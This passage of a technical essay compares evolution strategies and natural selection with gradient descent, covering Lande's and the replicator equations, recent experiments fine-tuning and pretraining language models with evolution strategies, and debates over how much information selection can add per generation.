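| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 89° |

The rows correspond to the three regimes that Sarkar and colleagues describe. ES recovers the gradient if σ shrinks faster than the critical rate of 1/√d as d grows. If σ is proportional to 1/√d, third derivatives can leave an error however large d becomes. If σ shrinks more slowly, the average update grows without limit for some smooth functions. Second derivatives add no error to the average update because their effects cancel between opposite mutations.

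The update in the last row correctly points to where the cloud would score better on average. That may be what the user wants, but the update is no longer gradient ascent on f.

The theorem describes the average over infinitely many candidates, so a finite population still has sampling error, with a penalty that grows with d. The theorem also doesn't cover training networks of on/off switches, because noise wide enough to cross their jumps falls outside the small-noise limit.

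### Lande's equation for the average traits of a population

In quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, the biologist Russell Lande derived a gradient formula for natural selection. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, places it at the core of the theory of how several traits evolve together. In terms of mean fitness, it reads

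Δz̄ = G × ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values, Δz̄ is its change in one generation, and W̄ is the mean fitness of the population. The gradient of ln W̄ is the selection gradient. G is the genetic covariance matrix, which contains the heritable variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair of traits.

With one trait, the derivation starts from the breeder's equation, Δz̄ = h²S. As *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* explains, S is the average trait after selection minus the average before it, and h² = G/P is the fraction of the trait's variance P that is additive genetic variance G. Suppose that the trait is normally distributed and that an individual's fitness depends only on its own trait. Shifting the distribution then changes the mean fitness W̄ at a rate of W̄S/P, by the same calculation that gave the ES update, with the population's own variation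 in place of artificial noise. Dividing by W̄ gives the slope of ln W̄ as S/P, so S is P times this slope. Substituting this into the breeder's equation cancels P, so Δz̄ is G times the slope of ln W̄.

With several traits, G can turn the change in trait averages away from the selection gradient. Suppose selection favours wolves with longer legs and lower body weight, with a selection gradient of (0.1, −0.05). Each trait has a genetic variance of 1, and the genetic covariance between them is 0.8. The trait averages then change by (0.06, 0.03). Average weight rises although selection favours lighter wolves, because genes for long legs tend to add weight. The change is 53 degrees from the selection gradient but still increases mean fitness.

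According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, traits under selection often do not change, or change in the opposite direction to the prediction, because they are correlated with traits that nobody measured. The same work lists two idealisations behind such predictions, an infinite sexual population and traits influenced by very many genes of tiny effect. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) notes that the breeder's equation also relies strongly on the parents' genotypes being normally distributed, which nobody can observe directly.

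### The replicator equation and the natural gradient

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the frequency pᵢ of each type i in a population:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F)

where fᵢ is the fitness of the type and F the mean fitness. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) identifies this as a natural gradient, meaning steepest ascent with a special measure of distance. The measure, the Fisher metric, divides the square of each small change in frequency by the frequency itself. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore counts as a much longer move than a rise from 50% to 51%. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) derives the equation from this metric and notes that, with constant fitnesses, mean fitness increases along its solutions.

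The direction of steepest ascent depends on the choice of distance. Suppose three types have frequencies of 50%, 49% and 1%, and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 10. Ordinary steepest ascent would raise the third type's frequency and lower the other two. Under the replicator equation, the second type at first gains more than twice as much frequency as the third, because it has far more members to reproduce. A type with a frequency of zero stays at zero however fit it would be, so selection alone can raise mean fitness only by changing the mix of existing types, whereas gradient descent on a network moves to weights that no network had before.

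In *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) connect this equation to Lande's. If the population follows a normal distribution, its mean moves by its covariance matrix times the gradient of mean fitness. In *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, Jaćimović (2022) also restricts the replicator equation to normal distributions and relates the result to natural evolution strategies, which compute natural-gradient steps by design.

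Over longer periods, selection in such a population resembles a more powerful method than gradient descent. Otwinowski and LaMont show that it also narrows the population most in the directions where fitness curves most sharply, so that the mean moves by

(Σ₀⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹ × ∇f

where Σ₀ is the initial covariance matrix, C the curvature of the fitness function and t the duration of selection. Take the bowl x² + 4y² as a loss, with the population centred on (2, 1) and a variance of 1 in each direction. After t = 1, the mean is at about (0.67, 0.11), and as t grows it approaches the minimum at (0, 0). That is a step of Newton's method, which uses curvature to jump straight to the bottom of a bowl.

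The jump is possible only because an infinite normal population already contains individuals near the minimum. In a finite population, selection removes variation until a few types dominate and the formula fails. Mutation or recombination then has to supply new types.

### A stripped-down model of natural selection

The mirror-image argument also works for a simple model of natural selection. A genome is a list of continuous numbers, and a fixed function f gives its fitness. A parent leaves one exact copy and one copy with a tiny mutation, equally likely to point in any direction, and one of the two becomes the next parent. Let win(δ) be the mutant's chance of being chosen when its fitness exceeds the exact copy's by δ, and assume this chance never falls as δ rises. A mutation ε with advantage δ and its mirror image −ε, with advantage −δ, then produce an average move of ½ε × (win(δ) − win(−δ)),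 which never points downhill. Over all mutations the sideways parts cancel, so the average move lies along the gradient.

The "parent" can also stand for the shared genome of a large population, if each mutation takes over or dies out before the next one arises. Otwinowski and LaMont cite a standard model of this kind, where a mutation's chance of taking over is proportional to its advantage. A mutation with a 1% advantage is lost 99% of the time. The average move is still uphill, even though most beneficial mutations are lost.

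If several mutations spread at once, the argument can still hold if sexual recombination mixes genomes thoroughly and each mutation's effect is too small to alter the effects of the others. Each mutation then spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness.

This may not make natural selection equivalent to SGD. One difference is step size. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a constant, while in the model the step can depend on the gradient's length in other ways, determined by the shape of win(δ). If win(δ) is a smooth curve with a positive slope at δ = 0, it is almost straight over tiny differences, and the learning rate is constant. If the fitter copy always wins, every average step has the same length, as at β = ∞. Adam and other practical optimisers also rescale their steps, so natural selection could still be placed in the same broad family. But that is a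 weak kind of equivalence, since engineers choose between Adam and SGD because the two train networks differently.

The noise in the model also differs from that of SGD. Suppose the slopes for two weights average zero over the training data but always have the same sign on any single example. SGD then moves both weights up or down together, while mutations in the model move them independently. Adding changing environments to the model could introduce correlations, for instance if wet years favoured one combination of traits and dry years another, but the proof does not show that the resulting noise would match that of SGD.

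The model also simplifies populations. Biologists usually define fitness by the expected number of offspring, whereas f in the model is closer to how well a genome suits its surroundings. Since rivals evolve too, the fitness landscape can change while the population adapts to it. The model cannot represent lasting mixtures of types or one species splitting into two. DNA changes in discrete letters, and real mutations are more likely in some directions than others. This bias would change the direction of the average move, as G does in Lande's equation.

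In the model, only the slope of f distinguishes one direction from another, so it is unsurprising that the average move follows the slope. Almost any search that makes tiny, symmetric trials would give the same result. The proof supports inferences that need only a local tendency to move uphill, but inferences about speed, noise or the particular solution reached need separate evidence.

### The same direction at a different speed

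On a tilted plane, a gradient step moves straight downhill. The β = ∞ search of Whitelam and colleagues moves downhill by about 0.4σ per mutation tried, but it also drifts sideways at random. Its downhill distance matches its sideways distance only after about πd mutations, whatever the value of σ. For a model with d = 7 billion weights, that is about 22 billion mutations.

Curvature slows the search further. In a bowl that curves equally in every direction, the slope changes the loss from a mutation of length σ√d by an amount proportional to σ, while curvature raises it by an amount proportional to σ²d. The search therefore rejects nearly every mutation unless σ shrinks like 1/d. This is stricter than the 1/√d condition in the ES theorem, where curvature cancels.

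An evolutionary algorithm can shrink its mutations as it approaches a minimum. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) proves that certain evolution strategies with adaptive step sizes converge linearly, with high probability, if they start with small enough steps and close enough to a minimum where the function curves upwards in every direction. Linear convergence means that the distance to the minimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration. Gradient descent with a suitable step size also converges linearly near such a minimum, but the factor can be very different.

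When mutations are not small, evolution can even move in a different direction from the gradient. After a large mutation, selection compares the fitness of two separate points, and the new point can lie beyond a ridge that can't be detected from the local slope. Crossing two distant parents can produce a child far from both, whose fitness can't be determined from the gradients at the parents. In a small population, a harmful variant can also spread by chance alone, a process called genetic drift.

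## Evolution strategies tested on large neural networks

Since 2025, several groups have tested evolution strategies (ES) on language models with billions of parameters. In the worst case, the number of evaluations ES needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d, which would make it useless for models this large. But ES can compete with standard methods in some kinds of fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a narrower task, using as few as 30 candidates per iteration. In pretraining, where a model first learns language from large amounts of text, ES has needed far more computation than backpropagation.

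### The experiments of 2017

OpenAI's 2017 work tested ES on Atari video games and control tasks, where the usual approach is reinforcement learning (RL). The RL methods in this section randomise a network's outputs and use backpropagation to make the rewarded outputs more likely. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), ES performed about as well as RL in these tests but was less sample-efficient. Its main attraction was that many computers could share the work. They need to exchange only scores, because each can regenerate the others' noise from known random seeds, whereas backpropagation across several computers requires exchanging gradients.

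In the same year, Zhang, Clune and Stanley used a network with about three million parameters to study how many perturbations ES needs to match a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). According to Dailey and colleagues' summary of the results, ES could match backpropagation per iteration with populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands. But an iteration with 100,000 candidates takes 100,000 evaluations, so ES matched SGD only in the number of iterations and used far more computation.

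Later accounts disagree about the size of OpenAI's populations. Qiu and colleagues give 10,000, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. Newer experiments have used both far larger and far smaller populations. Sarkar and colleagues ran a population of 1,048,576 on a single graphics processor (GPU), and Qiu and colleagues used populations of 30 on models about a thousand times larger than those of 2017.

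### Fine-tuning with 30 candidates

Qiu and colleagues adjusted every parameter of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The reward depends on the finished response, so it doesn't indicate which step of the reasoning went wrong.

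Each ES run lasted 500 iterations and scored 15,000 mutated models. The baselines were two standard RL methods, PPO and GRPO, which got the same total number of evaluations on training questions. PPO limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the others in the group. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 test problems that each model solved.

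| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

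On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. In most cases it reached the accuracy of the RL methods with less than 20% of their evaluations.

ES also needed little more memory than running the model, because it had no gradients to store and kept only a random seed for each candidate. The program used the seed to add noise to the weights one layer at a time, scored the candidate, and then regenerated the same noise to subtract it.

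This result is consistent with the cheap gradient principle, because backpropagation can't compute the gradient of the reward here, so RL, like ES, has to use scores to learn which answers are good. Qiu and colleagues suggest that RL learns this less reliably because it makes a random choice at every token, or piece of text, and the randomness accumulates over a long answer. ES draws its noise once per candidate, and the candidate then always picks its most likely next token.

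Qiu and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which the complexity of searching over weights grows with the square of the number of parameters, while that of searching over outputs grows with the fourth power of the number of steps before the reward arrives. The analysis implies that ES does relatively better when answers are long and only the final result earns a reward.

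RL can reinforce only answers that a model already produces occasionally, and the smallest Qwen model almost never solved a problem. Mutating the weights produces different models, some of which may find answers that the original would hardly ever have sampled.

These experiments cover only one kind of puzzle. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for all seven models but tuned each RL method separately for each model, which should favour RL. However, they tried only four combinations of settings per model, and the RL methods were sensitive to these settings, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

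In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for giving short answers. Across four runs, the final reward had a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008 with ES and 0.038 to 0.062 with GRPO. Consistent results reduce the need for repeated runs. However, the experiment used only two training questions and eight test questions, so it is weak evidence about reliability on larger tasks.

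### Equal evaluations or equal time

Sarkar and colleagues found that ES and RL were more evenly matched on mathematics problems. They used ES to fine-tune a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, testing 2,048 candidates per iteration, and compared the results with published RL results from similar settings. Both methods raised the average score on five tests from 28.0% to 41.4%. Each did better than the other on two tests, and they tied on the fifth.

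In other comparisons, Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same hardware and running time instead of the same number of evaluations. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35% with ES and 23% with GRPO. ES could generate 1,024 answers in parallel on the GPU, while GRPO could generate only 64 because backpropagation takes more memory. ES made 618 updates and GRPO made 915. If each update used one such batch, ES generated about 11 times as many answers as GRPO.

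ES therefore won that comparison on speed, probably with worse sample efficiency. It was also helped by the choice of model, an RWKV recurrent network, whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, which leaves memory for more candidates. The same memory saving let Sarkar and colleagues fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model for which GRPO was infeasible on their hardware. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had risen from 13% to 30%.

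EGGROLL speeds up evolution strategies (ES) by changing how they generate noise. Ordinary ES needs a separate noisy copy of every weight matrix for each candidate, so a GPU spends most of its time moving weights instead of multiplying them. In its simplest form, EGGROLL builds the noise for a matrix by multiplying a column and a row of random numbers. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix then needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. All candidates share the multiplication by the unmutated weights, and each adds a small correction for its own noise. This made training with large populations over a hundred times faster, at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Each candidate's noise has a very restricted form, but averaging over many candidates removes that restriction.

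### When every offspring is worse than its parent

ES might succeed with a population of 30 because the population contains a few good models by chance and ES moves towards them, or because the scores indicate a useful direction even if none of the models is good. Dailey and colleagues tested this by scoring the current model (the parent) alongside its mutated copies (the offspring). For long stretches of training, all the offspring scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

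They use the term "evolution strategies paradox" for cases where the expected change in the parent's reward is positive even though all N offspring have scored below the parent. Their main experiments fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, for 500 iterations with 30 offspring each. A substantial fraction of the offspring beat the parent at the start, but that fraction fell to zero partway through training. The effect was clearest when every candidate was scored on all 800 training problems, because larger batches make the scores less noisy. It also appeared in another language model and in a 60,000-parameter image classifier that started from random weights.

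Dailey and colleagues explain the paradox by three mechanisms, one of which is curvature. They took the Qwen model at several stages of training and made 300 mutations at each of several sizes. Before fine-tuning, larger mutations spread the scores out but hardly changed their average. By iteration 100, larger mutations consistently lowered the score, and by iteration 500 the effect was stronger. In Sudoku, offspring produced by mutations of the size used in training then scored several standard deviations below the parent.

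The scores are still useful for comparing directions. In a space with billions of dimensions, random mutations all have almost exactly the same length. If the reward curves downwards about equally in every direction, the curvature lowers every mutation's score by about the same amount, and ES removes this shared loss when it subtracts the mean score. The remaining differences come largely from the slope. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 directions at different lengths. Directions that did relatively well with large mutations also tended to do relatively well with small ones, although the correlation weakened as the difference in length grew.

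The third mechanism is averaging, which partly cancels the parts of the mutations perpendicular to the gradient. In these experiments, the noise size σ was 0.001, the step size α was 0.0005 and N was 30, so an update was about one-eleventh as long as a mutation. The penalty from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the update's penalty was about 1/120 of a mutation's. With exact scores, the update still moves uphill half as far as a mutation that scores one standard deviation above average.

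Suppose the parent solves 60% of the problems. Curvature lowers each mutation's score by 5 percentage points, and the slope adds or subtracts 1 point for a typical mutation. An uphill mutation scores 56% and a downhill one 54%. Both are worse than the parent, but ES compares them with their mean of 55%, so it moves towards the first and away from the second. With 30 offspring, the update gains 0.5 points from the slope and loses about 0.04 to curvature, so the parent improves to about 60.5%.

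To test whether averaging was necessary, Dailey and colleagues ran a version that took only the best of the 30 offspring and shortened its mutation to the length of a normal ES update before applying it. This version still improved the model over 500 iterations, which confirms that even the large, harmful mutations point in useful directions. Ordinary ES did significantly better, though, and a simple calculation suggests why. On a tilted plane with exact scores, the best of 30 random mutations is about two standard deviations better than average. When shortened to the length of an ES update, it moves only about 37% as far uphill as the update does.

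Some smaller mutations do beat the parent, but the model improved much less when Dailey and colleagues tried them on Sudoku, with σ at 0.0001 and 0.00025. When they moved the weights gradually along a line, accuracy fluctuated over distances much shorter than a normal mutation. These fluctuations act like errors in the scores, and with small mutations they mask the effect of the slope.

### Why a few perturbations can be enough

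The averaging argument does not explain why the model still works after moving 15,000 times as far sideways as forward. That much sideways movement should do a lot of damage unless the model is insensitive to most of it.

How much damage it does depends on the effective dimension. One measure of this is the effective rank, r, which is the sum of the curvatures in all d perpendicular directions divided by the largest curvature. If all directions curve equally, r equals d, but if 1,000 directions curve equally and the rest are flat, r is 1,000 however many parameters the model has.

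In the model of Dailey and colleagues, the best ES step is N/r times as long as a gradient step, rather than N/d times, when scores are exact and N is well below r. For r = 1,000 and N = 30, ES would need about 33 iterations to match one gradient step, rather than 233 million.

Malladi and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2023 to explain the success of MeZO, a fine-tuning method that uses only one pair of opposite mutations per iteration. They showed that if the effective rank r is low near the current weights, the slowdown compared with SGD depends on r instead of the number of parameters d. The proof assumes that r is low and does not show that this is true of any particular model, so it explains only how MeZO could work.

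MeZO's main benefit is that it needs little memory. *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that MeZO uses about as much memory as running the model, while first-order fine-tuning can use up to 12 times as much. The paper describes MeZO's performance as competitive with first-order methods, but Qiu and colleagues write that it did no better than other baselines.

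The curvature of language models also seems to have a structure that better-chosen noise can exploit. Zhang and colleagues use different amounts of noise for different blocks of weights, such as separate matrices in a layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only 291 such blocks. Small helper networks, trained with gradients once per base model, choose the amounts. Across 28 combinations of model and task, this method reached a lower training loss than the strongest competing zeroth-order method in 82.1% of cases, and its accuracy was 2.5% higher on average. It used the same total amount of noise as MeZO, so the improvement came from distributing the noise better.

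The distance the weights move is more direct evidence that most directions hardly matter. Dailey and colleagues cite a finding by Hoy and colleagues that the total drift of the weights under ES matches that of a random walk to within a few percent. For 500 iterations with the settings above, the formula gives a distance of about 170. The uphill steps add up to at most about 0.25 of this on average. A model that moves this far in essentially random directions and still improves at its task must be very insensitive to most of them.

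Another possible explanation is that good solutions are common near the weights of a pretrained model. Dailey and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Liang and colleagues and by Gan and Isola, as showing that many directions around large pretrained models lead to improvement. This fits the start of the Sudoku and Countdown runs, when many of the offspring beat the parent. It can't explain the later progress on its own, because by then no offspring beat the parent.

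The effective rank can also help explain the paradox. Dailey and colleagues measure it slightly differently, as the square of the total curvature divided by the sum of the squared curvatures. Suppose this measure is 100, the mutations have the best size and the slope is small. In their model, the average offspring then scores five standard deviations below the parent, so it is very unlikely that any of 30 offspring will beat the parent. An effective rank far below 7 billion can therefore produce the paradox while still letting ES make progress.

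Dailey and colleagues also varied the population size N and measured how much a single update helped. On Sudoku, the improvement rose with N and levelled off at around 30, but they kept the step size α constant. Once the sideways penalty is small, extra candidates add little unless the update also becomes longer. By the same formula, a larger population allows a larger α, so the plateau doesn't mean that 30 is the best population size in general.

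Small populations can work without pretraining. The image classifier with 60,000 parameters started from random weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits with just 16 offspring per iteration. However, recognising digits is easy, and learning language from scratch may depend on far more directions.

### Pretraining with ES

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss depends smoothly on its weights. Backpropagation can therefore compute the exact gradient for each batch, which it can't do for the rewards in Countdown. That gradient gives much more information about how to change the weights, so ES loses the advantage it had over RL.

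Sarkar and colleagues tested ES in this setting with a network designed for it. The network is recurrent, so it reads text in order and carries a memory from one character to the next. Its weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, and all its calculations use integers. Values that exceed the integer range are clipped, which makes the calculation non-linear and takes the place of activation functions, the non-linear steps that most networks need between layers. Ordinary backpropagation isn't suited to this network because rounding and clipping leave it without useful slopes.

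The update rule also works with integers. The program tests candidates in opposite pairs and records only which candidate in each pair did better. It combines these results for each weight and moves the weight by one unit if the evidence in one direction passes a threshold.

The best run had 1,048,576 candidates and reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer, the standard type of language model, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation and plain SGD. Guessing all 256 possible bytes with equal probability would give 8 bits. Both models had six layers of width 256, which is tiny for a language model. Sarkar and colleagues' formula for the size of the integer network gives about 4.9 million parameters.

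Both methods used 16 sequences of text per update, but ES used far more computation. ES updated its weights after each candidate had processed 100 characters. With the largest population, the candidates made about 105 million predictions per update, on only 1,600 different characters. If the Transformer's sequences were equally long, computing its gradient took about as much work as 3,200 to 4,800 predictions. By this count, ES did over 20,000 times as much work per update as backpropagation.

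The difference was much smaller in GPU time. Sarkar and colleagues report that the largest ES run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. This is probably partly because GPUs process 8-bit integers very quickly and work most efficiently on large batches, while a batch of 16 sequences leaves much of a GPU idle. The factor of 180 therefore depends on the hardware and batch size, and might not hold for a larger training run.

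The lower loss is hard to attribute to ES because the two networks had different architectures. One was recurrent and used integers, while the other was a Transformer and used 32-bit floating-point numbers. The recurrent network may have been better suited to predicting characters at this size. The Transformer was also trained with plain SGD, a weak optimiser for Transformers, which developers usually train with Adam or similar methods. Training the same differentiable network with both methods would separate these effects. The experiment does show that ES can train a network that ordinary backpropagation can't, to a loss similar to that of a small conventional model.

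This result required large populations. With two candidates per update, roughly as in MeZO, the loss was much worse on the same data. The ratio of sideways to forward movement gives a rough idea of why, although its formula assumes a different update rule from the integer one used here. For 4.9 million parameters, the ratio is about 1,560 with two candidates and about 2 with a million. Keeping it at 2 for a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 1.5 billion candidates per update. A low effective dimension could reduce that number, but the poor result with two candidates suggests that this effect is weaker in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

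Sarkar and colleagues see a use for ES when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, since a larger population can learn more from the same text. In their other runs, however, populations of 262,144 and 1,048,576 gave nearly identical results when each update used only four sequences. They estimate that a population needs about one sequence per 4,096 candidates to come close to its best performance. The largest population would therefore need 256 sequences, 16 times as many as in the main experiment. A proper test of ES's usefulness when data is scarce would also let backpropagation use 180 times as much computation, for example on a larger network or on several passes over the data.

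*EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining much larger models with ES, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The loss fell steadily over 1,000 iterations. Each candidate was evaluated on 5,000 text samples, which amounts to 150 million sample evaluations on at most 10,000 lines from novels. A falling loss on so little text is weak evidence that the models learned language in general.

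It is also unclear whether the training started from scratch, because the published algorithm lists pretrained parameters as its starting point. Liu and colleagues report that ES used less than a quarter as much memory as gradient training for models with at least 4 billion parameters. They don't report a matching comparison of the loss, and they acknowledge that ES may be less sample-efficient.

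## How much information one generation or one training step can fix

In some models of evolution, natural selection can add only about one bit of information to a species per generation. This limit is often claimed for evolution in general, but other models allow more. A bit is the information that halves a set of remaining possibilities, so three bits pick one of eight. A training step can absorb hundreds of thousands of bits, so where the one-bit limit holds, evolution learns far less per generation than training can per step. Some kinds of training, however, are limited to a few hundred bits per step.

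### The counting argument

If two parents have 16 children on average and the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 can become parents themselves. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection supplies at most 3 bits of information per generation. With four children per pair, the limit is 1 bit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) puts mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation. Many mammals have more than four young, so their limit is higher, but selection doesn't reliably remove the least fit.

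In this argument, the whole gene pool gains that one bit, and different genes compete for it. If one mutation gives 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, animals with only the first will usually out-reproduce animals with only the second. The stronger mutation therefore interferes with selection for the weaker one.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went on to calculate how much meaningful DNA selection could protect from copying errors:

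1. Copying changes about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation.
2. In the long run, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as copying adds them. A mutation that always kills its carrier causes one death. A mutation with a 0.01% chance of killing each carrier may spread to 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Either way, removing one mutation takes about one death.
3. Every letter that matters therefore needs the same amount of selection, however important it is. One bit of selection can protect about 100 million letters, which together pick up about one error each time the genome is copied.
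4. DNA has four letters, so each position holds at most 2 bits. The total is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, so at most about 3% of it could be meaningful. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces the idea of such a ceiling to the biologists George Williams and Motoo Kimura, and perhaps to Ronald Fisher.

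Yudkowsky tested the argument with a simulation in which each pair had four children with randomly mixed genes and the fitter half of the population survived. The results did not match the prediction. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information selection could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. A mutation rate ten times lower supported 100 times as much information, not the ten times the argument predicted. If this held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a notice that the 25-megabyte calculation should be considered a failure, but still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

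The calculation probably goes wrong at the second step, because one death can remove many mutations. Suppose genomes carry 100 mildly harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the half of the population with the most mutations dies. This one round of selection lowers the average by about eight mutations, to 92. Recombination then mixes the surviving genomes and restores much of the spread, so selection can do the same again.

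We can apply this to a genome in which all 3 billion letters matter equally. Each newborn has about 30 new mutations, and no species could survive 30 deaths per birth. But if selection always removed the worse half and recombination mixed genomes freely, the population would settle at roughly 2,000 harmful mutations per genome. Individuals would then differ enough in their number of mutations for selection to remove 30 per genome in every generation. This model also gives the inverse-square pattern that Dai found. Real limits are tighter, since chance causes many deaths and neighbouring genes on a chromosome are usually inherited together.

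The number of DNA letters that matter is also a poor measure of how much selection has contributed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined writing software in which most of the code is random or copied, and the programmer gets only a few chances to fix a single bit. Much of the program can matter even though the programmer chose very little of it. Yudkowsky replied that copying can produce more working DNA than selection specified, but that selection still has to protect every letter of it.

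Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, give an extreme example. In one version of a standard model, each letter of a genome affects the value of every other letter. If a genome of 5 million letters starts out random, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would do harm. Counting the letters that matter gives 10 million bits, although selection changed only about one letter in 300,000. For humans, the same method gives at least 49 megabytes, because selection acts against changes to at least 7% of the genome. That is about twice the withdrawn ceiling, but both figures are very rough.

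### One bit or thousands

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. A genome with a one in 1,024 chance contains 10 bits. Kimura found that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness lost in replacing one version of a gene with a better-suited one. He estimated a total gain of about 100 million bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, or one bit every five years.

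*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit, first published in 1995, on how fast a species can gain information that shows in its members' bodies or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also gains one bit. With n offspring per pair, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, the same as in the counting argument. Worden argues that the limit also holds for species that reproduce sexually.

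In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for sexual reproduction. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but on the order of √G bits with recombination.

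If G = 10,000 and each site is equally likely to be good or bad at first, genomes have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 40. Without recombination, selection would soon use up this variation, leaving only new mutations to select from. With recombination, parents with different good sites have children who again vary widely, so the average keeps rising. In a large population, nearly all 10,000 sites become good within about 250 generations. If each site determined a visible trait, this would be 10,000 bits by Worden's measure, an average of 40 per generation, compared with Worden's limit of 1 for four offspring per pair.

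The two results therefore conflict even when both use the same measure. Worden's main objection is that MacKay treats fitness as a sum when it behaves more like a product, because a protein works only if the whole chain folds correctly, and a cycle of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme is missing. Worden also objects that only someone who already knew which sites were good could measure MacKay's information. Worden concedes, however, that the 1995 proof was not rigorous.

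MacKay's result doesn't change if each good site multiplies fitness by 1.02 instead of adding a fixed amount, because the ranking of individuals stays the same and the same half survives. Stronger interactions between sites do matter, such as when a mutation helps one genome and harms another. Peck and Waxman describe how evolution without interactions changes about 75% of the letters in a random genome and reaches the best possible one. When every letter interacts with every other, it stops after very few changes. Real genomes lie somewhere in between, so MacKay's rate is too optimistic for them, but this doesn't show that Worden's lower limit holds.

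Worden gives an example of slow evolution that also depends on how traits interact. In it, a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each giving a 2% advantage. By chance, one individual in 16 already has what a given stage requires. That type takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so ten stages take 1,300 generations, and the species gains 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes each stage has to wait for the one before. If the stages were useful independently, recombination would let them spread at the same time. A hundred independent traits of this kind could bring 400 bits in 130 generations, or 3 bits per generation, while the fitness of individuals varied by only about 10%.

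The size of the limit affects what one can infer about brains. Worden assumes that a tenth of a bit per generation goes into brain design, which gives at most about 10 million bits since complex animals appeared. On this basis, humans share all but a few per cent of their brain design with other primates, but this argument would fail at MacKay's rate.

### A bound that grows with the population

The most general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes. Suppose that a site would be good half the time without selection but is good 90% of the time with it. The information is

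0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

A site that selection always keeps good contributes 1 bit. The same formula works for the genotype frequencies of a whole population, where the authors prove that

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce:

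C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is the fitness of that genotype divided by the mean fitness. If everyone is equally fit, C is zero. If half the population has all the offspring, w_g is 2 for that half and C is 1, which is the one bit of the counting argument.

The bound includes the factor N because producing N offspring with k parents each means drawing kN parents. Selection changes the probabilities in each draw by C bits compared with drawing at random, so all the draws together can supply up to kNC bits. In an asexual population of 1,000, where half the individuals are 1% fitter than average and half are 1% less fit, C is about 0.00007 and the bound is 0.07 bits. If the differences are 10%, C is about 100 times as large and the bound is 7 bits.

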